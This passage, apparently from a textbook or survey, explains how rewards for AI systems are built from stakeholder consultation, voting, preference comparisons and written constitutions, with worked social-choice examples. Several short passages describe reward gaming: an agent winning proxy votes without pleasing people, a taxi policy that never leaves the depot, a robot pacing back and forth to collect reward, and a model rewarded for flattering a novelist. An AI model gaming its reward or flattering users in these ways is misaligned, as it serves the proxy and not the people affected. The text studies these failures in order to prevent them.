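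Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, fell from 68 under the staff's choices to 42 under the algorithm's. The median distance also fell, from 6.15 miles to 5.5, so spreading the food more evenly did not require longer drives. However, no volunteer drove these routes. The test also compared the algorithm with busy staff choosing by hand, so it does not show that consulting 23 people gives better results than having one sensible engineer choose the weights.

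The clearest benefit of consultation was that people learned about each other. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but found that many did not. Participants generally thought the algorithm was fair, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that the same kind of vote could govern AI systems built from parts that different groups contribute, although its researchers ran their own systems centrally.

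### Language models in place of the parties

The charity's method took four or five sessions per person, and it ranks recipients for one donation at a time. A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward that still works when summed over hundreds of steps.

A much quicker way to get a reward function is to have a language model write it as code from the designer's description of the task and the data the agent will observe. Engineers usually then train an agent with that function, watch what happens and ask for a better version. This is impractical if each trial is slow, expensive or dangerous.

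*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes a method for such cases, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS). It produces a reward without running the agent, even in a simulator. One example in the paper is a policy that tightens and loosens restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. Following a fixed sequence of prompts, they list the aims that people might have, discard any they cannot measure with the available data, and write the rest as short Python functions, called features. For the pandemic, these might be the share of the population that is critically ill, the strictness of the restrictions and the hospitals' capacity. The models also estimate how low and how high each feature's total could be over a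 whole run.

The second stage learns the weights. EARS draws a random total for each feature from that feature's range and calls the resulting list an imagined trajectory. The list does not come from a simulated epidemic and may be physically impossible. A person or a language model then chooses between two of these lists, which differ in at most two features to make the choice easier.

Suppose the reward subtracts 1 for each day of strict lockdown and v for each critical case, and we want to find v. A health official prefers 40 days of lockdown with 200 critical cases to 10 days with 500. The official accepts 30 extra days to prevent 300 cases, so v is more than 0.1. The official then decides that preventing 100 cases is not worth 50 extra days, so v is less than 0.5.

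To choose the next question, EARS generates many pairs and picks the one on which the remaining weights disagree most. If 30 extra days of lockdown would prevent 1,000 cases, the net benefit is 1,000v − 30, which is between 70 and 470. The lockdown is better at every remaining value of v, so the answer would not narrow the range. If the 30 days would prevent only 100 cases, the net benefit is between −20 and 20, and the answer will rule out half the remaining range. When people's choices may contain errors, EARS can instead use the Bradley–Terry model and pick the pair whose predicted answer is least certain.

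Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS in three simulations that Pan and colleagues had used to study faulty rewards: the pandemic, insulin dosing and road traffic. Each came with two reward functions representing different sets of aims. A language model turned a summary of each function into the sort of description a careful person might write. Direct prompting (asking a language model for the reward) and EARS both worked from this description, and in EARS a language model also made the choices. The scores below are Trajectory Alignment Coefficients, which are 1 if the new reward ranks runs in the same order as the original and −1 if it reverses that order.

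| Aims | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: few critical cases, light and stable restrictions, no tightening when infections are rare | −0.37 | −0.43 |
| Pandemic: the same, without the last aim | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Glucose: low health risk, little insulin | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Glucose: low cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic: steady flow, safe gaps, smooth driving | 0.27 | −0.03 |
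| Traffic: high average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 |

EARS did much better on the first glucose task, slightly better on three others, and clearly worse on the first traffic task. On the first pandemic task, both methods produced rewards that tended to rank runs in the wrong order, and the difference between the methods was well within the margin of error.

The pandemic failure probably has to do with the description. The original reward subtracts 0.1 for each step under the strictest lockdown, but 10 for tightening the restrictions by one level when nobody is infected. One badly timed change therefore costs as much as 100 steps of full lockdown, in a run of 192 steps. The description advised the agent to be "very hesitant" to tighten when infections are low, and nobody would guess a factor of 100 from that. With a more detailed description that included the exchange rates between terms, EARS scored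 0.32 and direct prompting −0.14. When the original reward function made the choices, EARS scored 0.73. (This last figure is somewhat flattering, because the researchers had to adapt the reward function to imagined outcomes, and did so using the same runs on which they calculated the score.)

The features EARS used greatly affected its score. When it skipped the conversation and drew its imagined outcomes from the raw data, which has 312 numbers per step in the pandemic simulation, its score on the second pandemic task fell from 0.94 to −0.05. The original reward function again determined the choices.

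No human stakeholders took part in the experiments, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they do not know whether people can reason sensibly about outcomes that could never happen. The experiments also involved no conflict between parties, since each run recovered one set of aims. The two glucose rewards could easily belong to a doctor and to a patient who pays for the insulin, but EARS has no step for reconciling them. It is most useful for drafting terms and questions for real parties to correct.

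### What a choice between two behaviours reveals

Learning weights from people's choices between clips of behavior requires an assumption about how they choose, usually that they prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people often judge the quality of the decisions in each clip instead.

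Suppose the mug-carrying robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the table, and starts three steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the table, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each equally often, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues measure each clip by its regret, which is the return that the agent's decisions threw away. If chance plays no part,

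regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the best return the agent could still get from a state. The robot's V is −3 at the start. After two steps forward it is −1, so the regret is −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0. After two steps back it is −5, so the regret is −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. Putting the difference into the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers the first clip is 98 per cent.

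The two models sometimes rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In another of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because it ends before the crash, but the second has the lower regret.

If people judge by regret but the software models them as judging by sums, it can learn the wrong reward. It would infer from the robot's clips that a step forward has a higher reward than a step back. But comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the zero point, so the software might learn a reward that gives 1.5 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back. Pacing back and forth would then earn a net positive reward again.

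Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the original, but that choices based on sums of reward do not guarantee this in several situations, such as when people choose without randomness. They also collected people's choices about a task on a grid. Regret predicted these choices better than sums of reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that better matched people's interests.

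The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when they lack expertise. A resident may see a taxi hold up six people without knowing whether it had a better route. If a taxi jumps a red light and luckily hits nobody, a passenger judging the outcome may be pleased, while a pedestrian judging the decision is appalled. They may value safety equally, so the designer should tell everyone whether to judge the decision or the outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their instructions.

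Comparing complete runs avoids much of the problem. If two runs start in the same state, both finish, and chance plays no part, the two models make the same predictions. EARS benefits because it compares totals for whole runs, whereas Christiano and colleagues compared clips of one or two seconds.

### Votes as the reward

The parties may find it easier to say which result they prefer than to agree on reward terms. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues therefore trained an agent to win votes.

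One experiment used an investment game for four players. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same number, between 2 and 10. Players can keep their coins or put some into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent. A rule then determines how much of the fund each player gets back. The agent had to find a rule that players would vote for.

Training the agent on live games would have taken too long, so the researchers trained neural networks to imitate people from earlier games. They made these virtual players more likely to vote for a rule the more it paid them relative to the coins they had started with. The agent's reward was the votes of these virtual players.

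New groups of people then played ten rounds under the agent's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which one to play again for money. To see how the three main rival rules differ, suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each poor player contributes both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rival rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets | Votes for the agent's rule against it |
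|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The agent's rule was close to the last of these, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When inequality was greatest, with 10 coins for one player and 2 for each of the others, the agent's rule got 47.4 per cent of the votes against that rival, and the difference between the two was not reliable. It won 62.4 per cent of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote.

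Nobody had to specify how much equality is worth compared with total wealth. The votes of virtual players are still a proxy, and an agent could learn to win them without pleasing people. But Koster and colleagues checked the result with votes from people who had played no part in the training.

They also tried replacing the imitations of people with virtual players that maximised their own earnings. The agent then learned to pay mainly the three poor players. In games with real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and the group as a whole earned less. Of the people who tried both rules, 57.2 per cent preferred the one trained on imitations of human play.

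Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a reward based on votes could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, and suggest adding protections to the objective. In this game the rich player could respond by keeping the coins, but a pedestrian outvoted by the taxi's passengers has nothing to withhold. The method also needs people who can try each policy and compare the results within an hour, which is possible in a game but not in a pandemic. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews related work on auctions and taxes.

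### A separate reward for each party

In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) keep the parties' wishes separate for longer. Each party has its own reward function, which scores every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. A single prediction model estimates how likely each outcome is, and the framework uses those estimates to calculate each party's average score for each action.

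Suppose an applicant has a 40 per cent chance of repaying a loan. The lender scores repayment at 1, default at 0 and refusing the loan at 0.5. Lending is then worth 0.4 to the lender, who would rather refuse. The applicant scores repayment at 1, default at 0.1 and refusal at 0.2, so the loan is worth 0.46 to the applicant, who would rather have it. They agree about the risk and disagree only about what the outcomes are worth. A single recommendation based on the prediction would hide that disagreement.

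A "compromise function" then picks one action from the parties' scores. The framework tries several such functions, ranks them on measures the user has chosen and weighted, and applies the best one to new cases. Vineis and colleagues report that in two case studies it did better on multiple measures than systems based only on prediction. This is limited evidence that consulting stakeholders helps, because the framework accepts synthetic rewards as well as ones from real stakeholders. The framework also assumes that the parties report their preferences honestly, although a party that knows how the compromise works may gain by exaggerating.

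Scoring every party's outcomes from 0 to 1 is a decision about fairness as well as a technical convenience. On the taxi's route, the worst outcome for a passenger might be arriving five minutes late, while the worst for a child on the pavement is serious injury. If both score 0, the compromise function treats them as equally bad. Whoever chooses the measures for ranking the compromise functions also has a good deal of influence over whose wishes prevail.

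### Keeping the aims apart until people can see the results

All these methods settle the trade-offs, directly or through a formula, before anyone sees the full range of what the agent could do. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward for each step and the return are both lists of numbers, one for each aim. Training produces a set of policies, and people then settle the trade-offs by choosing among them.

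The designer can discard a policy if another does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. The remaining policies are called the Pareto front. The taxi's fast drive (10 minutes, 6 people waiting), slow drive (13 minutes, 1 waiting) and main-road route (15 minutes, nobody waiting) all stay, because each faster option leaves more people waiting.

A simple way to find such policies is to train an agent many times with different weights. If the weights add up to 1 and the designer tries them in steps of a tenth, this takes 11 training runs for two aims and 1,001 for five. It takes less computation to train one network that takes the weights as an input, and a user can then change them without retraining it.

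Weighted sums can miss policies that people might want. Suppose the taxi has a fourth way of driving that takes 12 minutes and makes 4 people wait. None of the other three beats it on both counts. But with a penalty of w minutes per person waiting, it beats the slow drive only if w is below 1/3 and the fast drive only if w is above 1, so no value of w selects it. If people care only about averages, this doesn't matter, because alternating between the fast and slow drives does better on both counts, averaging 11.5 minutes and 3.5 people waiting. But if residents insist that no trip make more than 4 people wait and passengers insist that none take more than 12 minutes, only the fourth way of driving meets both conditions, and finding it requires a method that does not depend on weighted sums.

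Keeping the aims separate is most useful when the parties disagree or their priorities are likely to change, and when they can judge results more easily than weights. Few people have an opinion about whether w should be 0.5 or 1.5, but many could say whether a taxi ride should take three minutes longer so that five people can cross without waiting. If everyone already agrees on how to trade one aim against another, as when all the terms are costs that one company pays, fixing the weights and training one policy is simpler.

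Offering a set of policies does not settle who chooses among them, and the set can be hard to understand when there are more than two or three aims. The extreme policies are worth examining closely because each was trained with nearly all the weight on a single term, so any fault in that term is likely to show. For example, a taxi trained only to keep people from waiting might never leave the depot.

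A good way for the designer to find what needs revising is to work out which weights the parties' choices imply. Suppose a panel of passengers and residents picks the fast drive at night, which implies that w is below 0.6, but picks the main road at half past eight in the morning, which implies that w is above 2. No single weight fits both choices. The panel may be inconsistent, but if its members explain that children are walking to school at that hour, the reward needs a new term, and the taxi needs a way of telling who is waiting.

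## Combining conflicting judgments into one reward

Even if the taxi's panel of passengers and residents keeps disagreeing, the designer has to combine their answers into one reward. The food charity in Pittsburgh did this openly, by choosing a voting rule and deciding how many votes each party would get. A company that fits one reward model to the pooled comparisons of many raters is also holding a vote, usually without choosing the rule. Designers can use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences, to identify that rule and its faults.

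### The vote inside a reward model

The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. If the data are unlimited and the model can give every answer to a request its own score, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks the answers in exactly the order of their Borda scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out this theorem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

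The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to an answer's score reduces the total penalty. Setting the derivative of the penalty to zero gives, for each answer y,

Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

where r is the fitted score and z is a randomly drawn alternative. The left side is how often y wins in the data, and the right side is how often the fitted model predicts that it will win. The right side is the same function of r(y) for every answer, and it rises as r(y) rises. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score. Ernst Zermelo published this equation in 1929, in a paper on tournament results.

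Suppose 100 raters compare three answers. Of these, 55 rank them A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to each other option. The fitted scores imply that 63 per cent of raters would choose B over A, but only 45 per cent do. Lowering B's score would correct that, but it would also lower the predicted share who choose B over C, which is already too low at 82 per cent.

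Training can turn this modest gap into a strong preference for B. In the standard method, the trained model gives answer y with probability proportional to y's starting probability times e^(k·r(y)), where k sets how strongly training favours answers with higher reward. If the three answers start out equally likely and k is 5, the trained model gives B 93 per cent of the time.

There is a case for B's victory, since no rater puts B last, while 45 put A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over answers that divide people, though its critics reply that this rewards bland answers.

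Before they fit the reward, many developers replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice, which treats the minority's votes as noise. This changes the rule for combining judgments to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of their pairwise contests they win. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the winner changes to A.

### Near-copies

Without C, A would have beaten B by 55 votes to 45 under either rule. Now suppose C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B. No rater has changed their mind about A or B, but every rater prefers B to C, and those extra wins put B's score above A's. A's supporters could respond by adding a paraphrase of A that everyone ranks just below the original. A would then lead again, with 0.70 to B's 0.63.

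This is a practical worry because developers usually sample the answers for comparison from a language model, which often produces the same answer in many wordings. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding a near-copy of one answer can substantially change the scores that the standard fit gives to other answers. The paper's remedy gives less weight to answers that have close neighbors. Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, and a comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

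The guarantee assumes that raters' choices change gradually as answers change, so that near-copies split the raters almost evenly. The example breaks this assumption because all 100 raters notice that C is worse than B. Suppose A has a weight of 0.5, and B and C have 0.25 each. If an answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win, A's weighted score is 0.525 and B's is 0.6, so B still wins. If only 68 raters preferred B to C, the standard fit would still put B first, but the weighted fit would put A first, by 0.525 to 0.52.

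Someone also has to define which answers are close. A measure based on wording would treat "Take this medicine with alcohol" and "Do not take this medicine with alcohol" as near-copies, even though they give opposite advice.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

When each answer can be scored independently, an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score. Real reward models cannot score answers independently, because they have to score answers that nobody has compared. They calculate each score from the answer's features, so changing one answer's score changes others too.

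*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when rewards are linear, meaning weighted sums of features, Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods can reverse a unanimous preference. In the paper's example, two groups of raters disagree about most of six answers but agree about one pair, and the best-fitting reward puts that pair in the opposite order from the one both groups chose.

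Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found a simpler example with a single rater. In a version with invented numbers, the features are detail and accuracy, and the rater cares ten times as much about accuracy.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

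The rater prefers A to C and C to B. Suppose the squares of the reward's two weights must add up to 1, so that neither can grow without limit. The best fit then has a weight of almost exactly 1 on detail and about 0.004 on accuracy, which puts B above C, contrary to the rater's preference. A differs so much from the other two answers that its comparisons largely determine the fit, and both favour detail. Ranking B and C wrongly barely worsens the fit because the difference between them is so small.

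Disagreement among raters keeps the weights small, so with many raters nobody needs to impose the limit on them. When raters disagree about a pair of answers, any reward with a large gap between the two incurs a heavy penalty from the judgments that favor the lower-scoring answer.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable limits on their parameters. For linear rewards, they show that unanimity holds if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and all involve differences of the same size. Real data do not meet these conditions, but the result suggests that choosing comparisons carefully may help.

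Other repairs change how the reward is fitted. Ge and colleagues propose filling the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer that wins the most pairwise majority votes, among those that a linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a small correction to each answer's score so that the unanimous preferences hold, along with as many majority preferences as possible. New answers have no correction, so only the linear part of the score can be used in practice. On one set of real preferences, that part alone violated unanimous and majority preferences 16 per cent less often than the ordinary linear fit.

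These reversals come from examples that researchers constructed, and hundreds of raters will rarely all agree about anything contested. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could then get the higher reward.

### How strongly people feel

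A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. In their model, each person values each answer between 0 and 1, and chooses between two answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by β. A larger β means people more reliably choose the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 means no loss.

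Suppose a chatbot can lay out its answers in many ways, only one of which works with a screen reader. For the 2.5 per cent of users who need that layout, it is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. For everyone else, it is worth 0 and the others are worth 0.01 each. With β = 5, the users who need it choose it over another layout 99.3 per cent of the time. The rest, who barely care, choose it 48.75 per cent of the time. Overall it wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other layout.

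One layout brings about 2.5 times the average benefit of any other. If each person answers only one question, the data look the same whichever layout it is, so a method choosing among many layouts has to guess and will almost always miss it.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method with one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. For ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting, they prove an upper limit equal to the square of this number.

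| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Bradley–Terry fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The loss grows with β because, at higher β, people with mild preferences choose almost as consistently as people with strong ones. When β is large, the worst-case loss from Bradley–Terry fitting is at least about β, twice the lowest worst-case loss that can be guaranteed.

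These limits apply if training can change the model without restriction. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the starting one, and the worst-case distortion of the standard method can then grow exponentially with β. The fitted scores are most accurate for the pairs that raters saw most often. If the starting model almost never gives the answers in those pairs, training can only select among other answers, whose scores may be in the wrong order.

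The choice of pairs also matters for public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' choices between two anonymous answers. It shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues warn that its ranking is highly sensitive to which models it pairs.

All of these are worst cases, so they do not measure how much value a typical chatbot loses. But the lower limit holds even with infinitely many people, so no amount of data is guaranteed to reveal what is best on average.

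### Nash learning

Some disagreements do not fit any set of scores. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these figures, A would have to score 0.69 higher than B, B 0.69 higher than C, and C 0.69 higher than A, which is impossible.

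Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a better reward model can make such cycles more of a problem. A model with crude features treats different answers as the same, so it misses real preferences between them. Finer features let the model tell those answers apart, but then it has more cycles to fit. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

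Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy using estimates of how often people prefer one answer to another, rather than a score for each answer. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium between two competing policies, which yields a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. For one request with a fixed list of answers, the result is a set of probabilities for giving each answer, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

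For example, suppose A beats B by 10 percentage points, B beats C by 20, and C beats A by 30. The maximal lottery picks A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Against A, the lottery loses an average of 5 points from the times it picks B and gains 5 from the times it picks C, so it breaks even. It also breaks even against B and against C.

Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, and Gölz and colleagues prove that this still holds when the trained model must stay close to the starting one. Exact copies of an answer don't change the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can, however close they are.

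One drawback is that a bare majority can always get its way. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always gives that answer. In the example with 55 and 45 raters, Nash learning always gives A, the answer that the 45 raters like least. When there is a cycle, people who ask the same question can get different answers by chance, which may be fine for a poem but is harder to defend for medical advice.

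### The worst-off group

Max-min training protects minorities by maximising the average reward of whichever group does worst:

choose the policy π that maximises the minimum over groups g of J_g(π)

where J_g(π) is the average reward that π earns by group g's standards. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a version for language models in 2024. They argued, as Gölz and colleagues recount, that the usual method can follow a majority and ignore a minority.

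Suppose the 55 raters value A at 1 and B at 0.6, and the other 45 value A at 0 and B at 1. Always giving B yields an average of 0.78 across all raters, but only 0.6 for the larger group. Max-min training gives B 71 per cent of the time and A 29 per cent, which raises the larger group's average from 0.6 to 0.71 and lowers the smaller group's from 1 to 0.71.

That calculation did not depend on the sizes of the groups. If the first group had 99 members and the second had one, the policy would be the same, even though always giving A would raise the overall average from 0.71 to 0.99. Whoever defines the groups therefore has great influence, because a group of any size can change the policy for everyone.

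Max-min training also needs a common scale for the groups' rewards. Comparisons do not fix the zero point of the scores, so a designer could make either group look worse off by subtracting a constant from its scores.

### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot can give different answers to different people. Developers can fit a separate reward model to each group of users, or learn a set of reward models whose combined choices match the whole population's. Separate models are simple to train if each user belongs to one group, but people usually belong to several, such as parents and people over 60.

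*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method for overlapping groups that needs only one comparison per user. The method keeps a lottery over answers for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the lotteries of all that user's groups, asks the user to compare two answers, and updates those groups' lotteries. With enough users, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer, and the limit on training allows the model to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

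The first test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The training data contained only one simulated choice from each person. One of the six overlapping groups was everyone together, and the others were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second test, a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The figures below are average distortions for whichever group did worst, so 1.28 means that the group could have got 28 per cent more from its own best fixed lottery.

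| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries that depend on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, random choice served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did. Nash learning raised the population's average but lowered the averages of several groups. Random choice did badly in the other test partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

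The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at some of the data, so the results may make the method look better than it is. The method also requires data on which groups each user belongs to, both in training and afterwards. The amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so a smallest group of 1 per cent of users requires about ten times as many users in total as one of 10 per cent.

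Giving each person a separate answer does not help when people share the result, as the taxi's passenger and the residents do. A chatbot can answer each person differently, but Halpern and colleagues warn that personalized answers can narrow what people see and reinforce what they already believe.

### More than one question per person

If half of the raters choose A and half choose B, they may all be indifferent, or they may belong to two camps with strong opposing views. The developer cannot tell which from one answer per person, but can test this by asking everyone to compare the same pair again a week later. If people judge afresh, the indifferent ones will repeat their choice about half of the time, while members of the two camps will nearly always repeat theirs.

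Halpern and colleagues describe theoretical work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover how preferences are distributed across a population, given some assumptions about the structure of those preferences. A developer could then train for the highest average, for the worst-off or for some other standard. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can provide similar information. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

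Extra answers from each person help only if the method tracks who gave them. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower limit on distortion still applies to Bradley–Terry fitting and Nash learning when each person makes several comparisons, because both methods pool all the answers. Many developers may already have the data they need, since paid raters usually make many comparisons each. To use it, developers would have to store each rater's answers together, which reduces the raters' privacy, and trust the assumptions about how preferences vary.

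### Strategic answers

Everything so far assumes that people answer honestly. Suppose A's 55 supporters know how the reward model works. If 36 of them claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda score falls from 0.725 to 0.545, and A wins with 0.55. Nothing in the comparisons distinguishes these 36 from people who really prefer C to B.

Max-min training can reward exaggeration in the same way. If the larger group claims that B is worth 0 to its members when it is really worth 0.6, A's share rises from 29 to 50 per cent. The larger group's true average rises from 0.71 to 0.8, and the smaller group's falls to 0.5.

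No rule removes the problem entirely. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner when three or more options could win. Every such rule either lets one person decide alone or sometimes lets someone get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Picking a rater at random and following that person's first choice makes honesty the best strategy. But it would choose A 55 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent, and those odds would not reflect that A's supporters find B quite acceptable.

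Some rules partly protect against dishonest rankings. Under the rule that Ge and colleagues propose, raising the winning answer in someone's ranking can never make it lose, so its supporters never need to hide their support. They might still gain by ranking its rivals dishonestly.

Mechanism design is economists' term for designing rules that encourage honesty, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) includes it among the topics in learning from human feedback. Most of the results above do not deal with it, because they treat comparisons as samples of what people really prefer. That assumption is reasonable for paid raters, who usually have little to gain from the trained model's behaviour, but much less safe when the parties know the rule and care about the result, as the taxi's passengers and the residents of the side street do.

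### What the mathematics leaves open

Even when people answer honestly and the strength of their feelings is fully known, someone has to choose a standard of welfare. A theorem can show which standard a method serves, but not which one a society ought to prefer. With the values in the max-min example, A wins a majority vote, B gives the highest average, and a mixture of the two does most for the worst-off group. Halpern and colleagues give a case in which two answers have the same average. One is worth 2 to everybody, and the other is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values together, favours the equal answer because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Despite the name, Nash learning does not use this standard.

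The result also depends on which raters are counted. If a company recruits 11 more raters who rank the answers B, C, A, the majority for A becomes a 56-to-55 majority for B, and Nash learning switches from always giving A to always giving B. The new raters may be just as honest and as typical of users as the others.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates what a model should do about disagreement from whose preferences define success. It shows how an overall figure can hide errors about particular groups. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equal-sized group prefer an option. A model that reverses the two groups' preferences would still correctly predict that half of all people prefer it. Checking each group separately would reveal the error, but the estimates would be less certain because each group has fewer respondents.

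## Public consultation on the rules that models are trained to follow

A company can change the result of a vote among raters by recruiting different raters, and outsiders could not detect the change from the fitted scores. Written rules are easier to inspect. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models partly on published rules, so anyone can read the rules, object to a sentence and propose a better one.

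### From a written rule to a reward

Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, starts from a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language. In the first stage, the model revises its own answers to fit the principles and learns from the revisions. In the second stage, which produces the reward, another language model, called the feedback model, receives a user's request, two possible answers and one principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). Developers then train a reward model on these judgments, as they would on people's comparisons. In the original version, people still judged which answers were more helpful, and the feedback model judged only which were less harmful.

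According to *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), the reward model learns from the probability that the feedback model assigns to each answer, not just from which answer the feedback model chooses. Each comparison uses a principle drawn at random, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. This makes it possible to calculate the effect of amending the principles.

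Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her first novel is ready for publishers. The frank answer is that it needs another draft, and the flattering answer is that it is ready. Under the principle "Choose the response that is most friendly", the feedback model gives the frank answer a probability of 0.2. Under a principle favoring objectivity, it gives the frank answer 0.9. If the constitution contains only these two principles, the average is 0.55, and the best-fitting reward is higher for the frank answer by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. Deleting the friendliness principle raises this gap to 2.2. If a second friendliness principle that also gives the frank answer 0.2 is instead added to the original two, the average falls to 0.43, and the reward is higher for the flattering answer by 0.27.

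An amendment therefore changes the reward without anyone writing code or collecting new ratings. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) stresses that people can inspect and understand such principles, which they could hardly do with thousands of separate ratings. But the 0.2 and the 0.9 come from the feedback model, not the text, and a different model might apply the same principle differently.

### A thousand Americans and a constitution

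*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 trial in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the public to supply principles for a model to follow. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

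Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing one. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.

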